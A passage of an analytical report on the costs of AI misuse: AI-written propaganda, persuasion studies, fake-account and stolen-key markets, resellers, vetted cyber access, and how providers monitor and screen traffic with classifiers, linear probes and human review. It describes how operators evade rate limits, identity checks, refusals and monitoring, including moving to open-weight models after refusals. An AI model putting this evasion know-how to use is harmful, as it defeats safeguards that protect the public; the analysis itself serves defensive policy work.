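If the open-weight model is 90% as good, and at least half of both models' drafts are usable, a detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to make the operator switch to it. Monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of 10 million posts. Musser gives $740,000 for usable shares of 75% and 70%, but the formula yields only about $96,000. If the two models are equally good, any monitoring makes the open-weight one cheaper. The best open-weight models of 2026 are probably nearly as good as the monitored ones for posts of a sentence or two.

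### The same campaign at 2026 prices

Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. A draft of that length cost 0.24 cents at GPT-4's 2023 output rate and costs 0.002 cents on GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the 10-million-post campaign recalculated with Musser's average labour costs, assuming 75% of drafts are usable.

| Method | Tokens | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | – | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
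| GPT-4 (2023), checked by people | $32,000 | $1.18 million | $1.21 million |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026), checked by people | $270 | $1.18 million | $1.18 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, checked by GPT-6 Luna | about $1,000 | – | about $1,000 |

A 120-fold fall in the token price cuts the total cost by less than 3% if people still check every draft. Like Musser's estimate, the first three rows exclude the cost of prompts. A separate 500-token prompt for every draft would add $200,000 on GPT-4 and about $670 on Luna, so the saving could be larger for an operator who gives detailed instructions.

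The last row assumes that Luna reads 500 tokens of instructions before it accepts or rejects each draft. Almost all of the remaining cost disappears, but only if the operator trusts the software to check the drafts. Musser noted that an operator who only wanted to distract people and didn't care about the quality of each post could already do without human checkers in 2023.

These totals cover only text. Musser warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

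### How well AI persuades people who agree to talk

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of AI against skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a frontier model, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat on a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved them.

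| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

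The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text and writing it faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. A 40-token post is only about 30 words, even shorter than the debaters' replies, so these results are little evidence of what a stream of AI-written comments can do.

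The conversations are cheap to generate. Six replies of 294 words each come to about 2,400 output tokens, which cost 9 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. The debaters earned £30 an hour before bonuses, or £7 for 14 minutes.

The 2026 experiments used only large commercial models, so they don't show that Luna would persuade as well as Astra. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training a model to persuade, and prompting it well, mattered more than making it larger. An operator could therefore probably get much of the effect from a small open-weight model.

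Getting people into a conversation is harder than persuading them once they are there. The study's participants had signed up and had to exchange at least two messages with their partner, but someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post. If one viewer in a thousand agreed to a conversation like those in the study, an operator would need a million views to get 1,000 conversations. The output tokens for those conversations would cost a little over a dollar on Luna.

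Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes another study, in which AI talked to voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. It shifted their views several times as much as a typical political ad does. Tadepalli nevertheless argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, and concludes that the laboratory results don't carry over. That conclusion goes a bit too far, since outsiders would find it hard to notice a covert campaign that changed minds through private messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the more cautious claim that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a study.

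### What Russian and Iranian operators spent their effort on

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to two influence campaigns, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both put much of their effort into looking like independent organisations or journalists.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees did much of the centre's published research, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

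One trick they reported needed very little text. They said they sent Peruvian schools an email that pretended to be from an education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warns that their reports are unreliable, because they also claimed responsibility for things they hadn't caused.

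The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US–Iran conflict to real publications. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. If each article ran to 1,500 words and went through ten complete rewrites, the tokens for all of them would cost about $100 at GPT-6.2 Astra's current rates. A further price fall would make little difference to the operators, who still had to find editors willing to publish the work.

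The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far their content spreads. It gave the Iranian articles a 4 and the comments a 2. The Russian campaign got a 5, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted.

Other mass-commenting campaigns have done no better. OpenAI found that in one campaign to flood Facebook comment sections, most comments got no response and none got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Over two and a half years, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations, and those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This may partly reflect what OpenAI can detect, because a comment campaign that passed for genuine public opinion would be less likely to appear in its reports.

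Some operators don't need a language model to fill a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The group's site carried copied articles, some years old or credited to the wrong author, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The operators used ChatGPT to write the posts advertising the site. Copying articles was already free, so cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of that part of the campaign.

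### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Businesses known as SIM farms keep thousands of phone numbers and sell the codes to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of what these codes cost in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. For comparison, generating ten posts a day for one account for a month costs 3.6 cents on GPT-6 Luna. This assumes the model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and conversation before writing each 40-token post, for a total of 300,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens.

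| Country | Price of verifying one account | Months of Luna text for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 137 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 90 |
| United States | $0.26 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 3 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 2 |

At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the month's text would have cost $9.72, 37 times as much as verifying a US account. With GPT-6.2 Astra it would cost $2.88, but a propagandist has little reason to use a frontier model for posts this short.

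An operator pays for verification once per account and for text every month, so how the two costs compare depends on how long accounts last. The next table shows the yearly cost of keeping 1,000 US accounts active on Luna.

| Average life of an account | Verification | Text | Saving if tokens become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $260 | $432 | 56% |
| One month | $3,120 | $432 | 11% |
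| One week | $13,520 | $432 | 3% |

A platform that removes fake accounts within a week therefore raises the operator's costs far more than another price cut would lower them. The operator also loses any followers the banned accounts had gained, a loss the table does not include.

A working fake account costs more than the code used to verify it. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller, compared with over 90% with another. If a seller charges 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account costs $1.24 at the lower success rate. Much of the difference in success rates comes from virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to block. An account also needs a history before it looks convincing. Scam workers in Gressel and colleagues' study quoted $70 to $100 for an identity, far more than the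 price of a code.

High prices in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, offer limited protection because a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. But WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so an operator needs local numbers and must pay local prices. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the increase, although other demand for accounts at election time could also raise prices. WhatsApp verifications average $1.02, so a 15% rise adds only about 15 cents.

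A fake comment costs much more to buy than to write. A 2022 study found that about $10 bought 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. The text of one such comment now costs 0.002 cents, so even if the text were free, sellers would have to charge almost as much. The same $10 bought 90,000 fake views, but a fake view doesn't mean anyone read anything.

### Swarms of AI personas

Some researchers expect AI to change how influence campaigns work, as well as what they cost. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of personas across several platforms. The personas could join a community, test many versions of a message and make a fringe opinion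 look like the majority view.

Cheap input tokens matter more here than in Musser's calculation, because an adaptive persona has to read far more than it writes. Suppose each persona from the example above also reads 50 other posts of 100 tokens each for every post it writes. Running 5,000 personas would cost about $930 a month on GPT-6 Luna, compared with about $274,000 a month at GPT-4's 2023 prices. A government could have afforded the higher price (the Internet Research Agency reportedly had a $10 million budget in 2014), but most small political groups could not.

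These sums show that a swarm is affordable, but they don't show that anyone would listen to it. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI raised an early version of this objection, telling Michigan Public (2024) that AI doesn't solve a propagandist's main problem, distribution. More posts compete for the same hours of attention, and a platform's ranking system may show most of them to nobody.

Both sides can cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as showing the limits of human-run campaigns, which are expensive and slow to adjust. But the agency already had hundreds of employees, and extra posts might have gone mainly to the same small audience. A swarm would have to find new readers, so its claimed ability to infiltrate communities matters more than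 its claimed ability to produce more text.

So far the evidence favours the sceptics. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. But large networks of fake accounts do exist. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions one of 200,000 accounts that X took down. At the Cambridge index's average price of 10 cents to verify an X account, verifying that many replacements would cost about $20,000. Generating a month of simple posts for them on Luna would cost $7,200.

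A campaign can also succeed without changing anyone's mind. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whom Jackson interviewed, traced how invented stories about Ukraine's president spread from social media to Google searches. They argue that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Such a campaign still needs attention, but it can benefit even from people who repeat a story to debunk it.

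The attention limit is weakest for harassment. A swarm that abuses one journalist or election official needs only that person to read the messages, and can drive the target out of public life before anyone realizes the accounts are fake. The limit also doesn't apply to propaganda written for machines. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

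## Rate limits and identity checks against stolen keys and resellers

Model providers apply most of their abuse controls to accounts. They can cap an account's usage, ask for a payment card or check the owner's identity. As with fake social media accounts, the less it costs to get another account, the weaker each of these controls is.

### What each control stops

A rate limit caps how much one account can use in a given time. It slows attacks that need volume, such as bulk phishing, but doesn't stop an attack that fits under the cap. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists free services that require only an email address, one of which allows about a million tokens a day. The romance scam estimated earlier uses about 200,000 tokens a day per victim, so one account with that limit could handle about five victims at once.

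A payment requirement keeps out people who can't pay and gives investigators a trail. It fails if the user pays with a stolen card, or pays cryptocurrency to a middleman who then pays the provider.

An identity check links an account to a person or company, so the provider can ban the owner as well as the account. It fails if the attacker uses someone else's identity or buys access from a reseller who has passed the check.

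If each account may use L tokens a day, then N accounts can use

total capacity = L × N

An account that costs A to obtain and lasts D days adds at least

extra cost per token = A / (L × D)

The cost is higher if the attacker doesn't use the full limit every day. The ARTEX operator who stole app-signing certificates used about 2.25 billion tokens a day, which would take 2,250 accounts if each were limited to a million tokens a day. The table shows how much the accounts would add to the price of a million tokens at that limit.

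| What an account requires | Lasts a day | Lasts a week | Lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, free | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Phone code, $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| Borrowed identity, $30 | $30.00 | $4.29 | $1.00 |

The 26-cent figure is the Cambridge index's average price for verifying a US account. The $30 figure is a rough guess based on the black-market price of iris scans for another company's identity system.

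The certificate operator paid an estimated 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. If accounts lasted a week, a phone check would have roughly doubled that, and a $30 identity would have multiplied it by more than 100. With a limit of 100 million tokens a day, however, the same identity would add only about 4 cents per million. An identity check therefore adds little to the cost of a large campaign unless the provider also keeps limits low or closes bad accounts quickly. Low limits also restrict legitimate heavy users.

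The price of tokens doesn't appear in the formula, so a price cut leaves the extra cost per token unchanged. A price cut can still weaken the control indirectly, because providers use rate limits to ration computing capacity as well as to prevent abuse. Anthropic, for example, raised Claude's usage limits when it announced a deal with SpaceX for more capacity.

### Stolen keys

An access key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies it can spend the owner's money, up to any limit the owner or provider has set.

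In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the people involved Storm-2139. Some built tools to get around the safeguards, others sold access in several tiers, and the customers made sexual images, often of celebrities.

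Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, seized a website their group depended on, and later named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft didn't publish the resale prices. One informant told its lawyers about a service with more than 3,500 users that was potentially stealing millions of dollars' worth of access, but this is weak evidence of scale because the informant was apparently a member of the group trying to shift the blame. The lawsuit clearly unsettled the group, and its members began exposing one another.

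*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes the same trade a year later, when a marketplace was reselling access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, had set up decoy AI servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The researchers linked the marketplace to one operator through shared infrastructure and an administration page that displayed the operator's alias. The recorded sessions were attempts on decoys, so their number is weak evidence of how much access the marketplace sold.

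Some leaked keys stop working quickly. Fishbein searched an archive of files submitted for malware scanning and found 647 distinct keys. All but three had stopped working, probably because providers search the same archive and revoke the keys they find. Many of the files were old, though, and a freshly stolen key would be more likely to work. Fishbein considers servers left open to the internet a more durable source of model access. Most of these run open-weight models, and an intruder can use them without an account, so a provider has no account to limit or verify.

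Falling prices weaken spending caps as a defence against key theft. If the owner sets the cap in dollars, even a strict one allows more tokens as they get cheaper. A $100 cap allows 2.5 million output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price and 200 million at GPT-6 Luna's. Willison, writing in July 2026 about an investigation into token resellers, complained that providers still don't offer strict caps on keys.

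The bill can also reveal a stolen key. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) advises companies to treat an unexpected jump in AI spending as a possible break-in. But the certificate operator's whole campaign, which used 36 billion tokens, would have added only $700 to $1,500 to a victim's bill. A large company could easily miss that increase, but an alert based on the number of tokens would have detected the campaign.

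### 24,000 false accounts

Resellers can also register their own accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

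| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore have stopped many real customers too.

Anthropic caught the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, and variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because it used several types. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up false accounts.

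A stricter identity check would have cost these AI developers little. At $30 each, 24,000 borrowed identities come to $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange. The same 4.5 cents would be a heavy expense for a scammer whose emails cost a fraction of a cent each.

Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so it benefits from attributing the accounts to them. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic and the White House misunderstand the resellers, which she says mostly serve a much larger public of programmers, students and hobbyists. She reports that resellers typically charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. Her account relies partly on informal conversations.

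Stolen cards could explain prices that low, but resellers could also offer them without stolen cards. Willison estimates that a $100 subscription covers about $1,000 worth of tokens. If so, a reseller who splits one among several customers, and sells all of it, can break even at 10% of list price. Qian doubts that such markups bring in enough profit. Developers told her that the real profit comes from selling records of customers' conversations as training data, though nobody has verified how common that is.

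In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, the suppliers responded by forging documents and by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the check for someone else. She adds that resellers can replace a banned account within hours. The check identifies only the account holder, so if a reseller's customer asks for help with a crime, Anthropic sees the reseller's internet address and whichever identity the reseller used.

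### What buyers of discounted access get

Buyers can't easily tell which model is answering them. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by sending the same questions to the resellers and the official services. For at least one model, seven of the ten cheap resellers gave answers noticeably different from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged full price or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large could still be chance (p = 0.07).

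One cheap reseller's "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the real model answered all of them correctly. The reseller's model scored about as low when Wu and colleagues tested it again 11 to 18 days later. A low score doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, since changed instructions or settings can also lower the score.

Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could confirm for only one of them that it billed customers for the extra tokens. Such billing can cancel the discount on short requests. A request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens costs 3.5 cents on GPT-6 Astra at list price. The same request costs 3.9 cents from a reseller that charges half price per token but bills for 4,200 extra input tokens.

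These were fairly respectable businesses that took credit cards or PayPal and had English websites. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at less transparent ones. They found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Fifteen of the resellers were run by people who didn't properly identify themselves. Of 24 model offerings tested at three resellers, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions when bought officially and about 37% when bought through the resellers.

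Most of the papers come from places such as China, where some official services aren't available. Regional restrictions have therefore pushed legitimate researchers towards models that may be mislabelled, so some of their published results may be wrong. A hacker who buys a discounted frontier model takes the same risk, and if they need frontier ability, the low price doesn't make up for a substitute that fails halfway through an attack.

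### Did price ever matter to people who steal access?

A fall in list prices doesn't affect a thief who uses a stolen key personally, because the thief pays nothing for the tokens. How long the key works and how much usage it allows are what limit the thief.

But most people in this market are buyers, who do pay. A reseller can't charge more than the official price for the same model, except to customers who can't buy it officially or want to stay anonymous. The table shows what Claude Fable 5.2 would cost at the reported discounts, compared with the full price of two small models. The discounts date from earlier in 2026, so current resale prices may differ.

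| Source of tokens | Input, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, official price | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Fable 5.2 at 40–60% off | $3.20–4.80 | $16.00–24.00 |
| Fable 5.2 at 10% of list | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, official price | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash via OpenRouter | $0.06 | $0.18 |

Stolen access to Fable 5.2 at 90% off still costs eight times as much as legitimate access to GPT-6 Luna. A scammer who only needs plausible emails has no financial reason to buy stolen access to a frontier model, and little reason to steal access to a small one.

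Cheap legitimate inference should therefore reduce demand for stolen access to older abilities. If a buyer's monthly usage costs $1,000 at list price, a 50% discount saves $500. If prices fall tenfold, the same usage costs $100 and the discount saves only $50, a small reward for letting the reseller read every prompt. No one has published the sales figures for stolen access needed to test this prediction.

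Three groups still have a reason to buy stolen or resold access: people who need the newest models, people in countries the providers don't serve, and people who want to hide their identity. Lower prices for small models don't help the first group, and the rise in frontier prices up to September 2026 probably made discounts on the newest models more attractive.

### Vetted access to the strongest cyber models

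The two leading providers no longer treat a paid, ordinary account as enough to get help with hacking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its general models block most cybersecurity work, but approved security professionals can apply for versions that block less. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
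| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations only | penetration testing |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | adults, businesses, governments | code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | approved organisations | authorised attack tests, vulnerability research |

Anthropic also has a third tier, Specialized Access, with fewer blocks and stricter security requirements. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1, which only some verified US organisations could previously use, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting access to the earlier Mythos Preview.

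OpenAI loosens the restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into the UK government's test network for $168, only for users with Red approval. Blue approval isn't enough. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November for finding exploitable flaws, requires a separate approval in addition to Red. OpenAI bans resale and warns that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval, so lower token prices don't help someone the company has turned down.

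An attacker could still steal an approved customer's login, which is worth more than an ordinary one. Anthropic is therefore requiring Defense Access users to adopt phishing-resistant logins and give up access keys by 15 December 2026. OpenAI considers hardware security keys and identity verification when deciding whether an individual is eligible. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, so a copied access key wouldn't work from the thief's own computer.

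Independent researchers lose the most. Someone who works alone testing companies' security can get the defensive tiers but can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, even with a client's written permission. A small firm can apply but has to wait for a decision. Anthropic requires every participant to let it retain their data, which may conflict with the firm's promises to clients. OpenAI forbids participants from building the access into a product for customers.

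Money is a separate obstacle for hospitals, utilities and other organisations with small security budgets. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. That may help an approved hospital, but it doesn't give a researcher who works alone access to the Red tier.

### Identity checks when renting chips

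An attacker can avoid model providers by renting a chip from a cloud company and running an open-weight model on it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, verify the identity of foreign customers. The American companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with malicious hacking.

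The second part came from an executive order that set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the identity checks are based on an earlier order from 2021.

Inference falls far below such a threshold. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use. If the certificate operator's model used 20 billion parameters per token, a plausible figure for a small model, the whole campaign took at most

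36 billion tokens × 2 × 20 billion = 1.4 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 1/70,000 of the reporting threshold. The Princeton hacking experiment used one chip and cost under $36, so it would look like an ordinary student project to a cloud company.

The identity checks have no minimum rental size, so they would cover a foreign customer who rents a single chip. They wouldn't cover American customers, or cloud companies outside the United States unless they resell American services. They would probably also miss people who buy tokens from a hosted model, because the proposal applies to services where customers can run software they choose.

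A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To comply, a data centre would have to check who its large customers are. But because the rule is aimed at significant computing power, it gives the data centre little reason to investigate someone who rents one chip for an afternoon.

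A check on every customer would affect small jobs more than large ones, because passing it costs about the same for both. A $30 borrowed identity would nearly double the cost of the $36 experiment but add very little to the cost of a large training run. The attacker could spread the $30 over many jobs by reusing the account until the cloud company closed it.

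## Monitoring and refusals by model providers, and the move to open-weight models

An identity check tells a provider who its customer is. To find out what the customer is doing, the provider has to examine the conversations, which takes computing time and sometimes staff time. Providers combine several kinds of screening:

- trained refusals, which a model learns during training and applies to requests it recognises as harmful
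- classifiers, usually smaller models that check prompts and answers and can stop an answer before the user gets it
- account-level analysis, which looks for patterns across everything an account does
- human review, in which employees read flagged conversations and decide whether to close the account

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that trained refusals have improved. OpenAI tested its models with cyber requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the prompts, so real attackers may do better or worse.

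Cheap inference lets an attacker make more attempts, which raises the chance that one gets past a filter. Account-level detection counters this. If OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from it, and the monitoring software takes in more context.

### What classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

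Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both numbers. They first replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that reads the two together, which worked better but cost 50% more. They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, so the larger one read only about 10% of the traffic. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this made screening 5.4 times cheaper.

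The last step was to add linear probes. While a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

probability = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no computation. The final system screens everything with a probe and sends suspicious cases to a second probe combined with a separate classifier.

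The last three figures in the table come from applying the researchers' ratios to the original 23.7%. They are rough because the versions guarded different models.

| System | Added computing cost | Effect on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 0.38% more refusals |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | about 36% | – |
| Small classifier in front | about 7% | – |
| With probes | about 0.9% | 0.05% flagged |

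In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got the final system to answer all eight test questions in detail. In a trial on real traffic, the classifier flagged 0.05% of it without blocking any. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

False alarms are probably more common for hacking than for chemical weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent, but a security tester and a criminal may both ask a model how to break into a server. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

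Monitoring agents also costs more than monitoring chats. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all of Astra's work with software tools, at "significant compute cost". That monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model rather than misuse by the customer, but a misuse monitor would also have to follow long runs.

### Human review doesn't get cheaper

A classifier runs on the same kind of chips as the model it screens, so automated screening gets cheaper along with inference. If screening takes 1% of the computing, it adds about 1% to the provider's costs at any price. Human review doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because an employee still takes as long to read a conversation.

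Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of conversations and each human review costs $5. Reviewing the flagged conversations then costs $5,000 for one million conversations and $50,000 for ten million. If 50 of the first million are real misuse and the classifier catches 40 of them, reviewers also read 960 false alarms, and each real case found costs $125.

The next table compares the cost of review with the price of the conversations, assuming each conversation uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, without caching.

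| Model | One million conversations | Automated screening at 1% | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $210,000 | $2,100 | $5,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $80,000 | $800 | $5,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1,000 | $10 | $5,000 |

Screening would probably take more than 1% on Luna, because a classifier is larger relative to a small model, but even 10% would cost only $100. Human review would cost five times what customers pay for the conversations. To keep review to 5% of Luna's revenue, OpenAI's staff could read at most ten conversations in a million.

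Scammers and propagandists would also choose small models, so the provider should expect the most fraud on the models that leave it the least money for human review. If prices fell tenfold and customers had ten times as many conversations in response, revenue and the cost of automated screening would stay the same, but human review would cost ten times as much.

A provider can have a stronger model read the flagged conversations first. At list prices, GPT-6.2 Astra could read 1,000 of them and write a short verdict on each for about $60. If Astra cleared 900, staff could review the other 100 for $500. But Astra might also clear some real cases, and nobody would notice unless staff checked a sample of the conversations it had cleared.

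### How far open-weight models trail

This screening works only while the customer keeps using the provider's model. The ARTEX operator switched to Chinese models after Claude refused him, and Musser calculated that, for propaganda, even light monitoring can make an open-weight model cheaper. How much an attacker loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones.

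On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI researchers Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. They took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index of models' hacking ability, and calculated how long before its release the best closed models had reached the same score. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

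Other estimates for hacking are similar or slightly shorter. The AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The lag seems to be shorter for general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) used Epoch's index of general ability and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the lag on general tests has not been shrinking steadily.

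The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* points out that Kimi K2.5, tested in January 2026, did worse on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark than Grok 4 from July 2025.

Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking task a model can handle doubles every 5.7 months, and the AI Security Institute's February estimate was 4.7 months. At either rate, a model six or seven months behind the leading models can handle tasks less than half as long. Capability can also jump suddenly between models. GPT-6 Astra broke into the institute's hardest test network on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, never did.

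Cheap tokens can make up for some of the lag, however. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models respond similarly, an attacker could close a six-month gap by buying five times as many tokens. After another fivefold fall in price, the larger number of tokens would cost the same as the smaller number does today.

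That probably overstates the attacker's prospects, since the result comes from one closed model, and a weaker model may get stuck at a step it can't solve however many times it tries. But this is still the clearest way that falling prices weaken a provider's refusals, because they make the substitute better value even though the refusals themselves don't change.

### What a safeguard buys in the meantime

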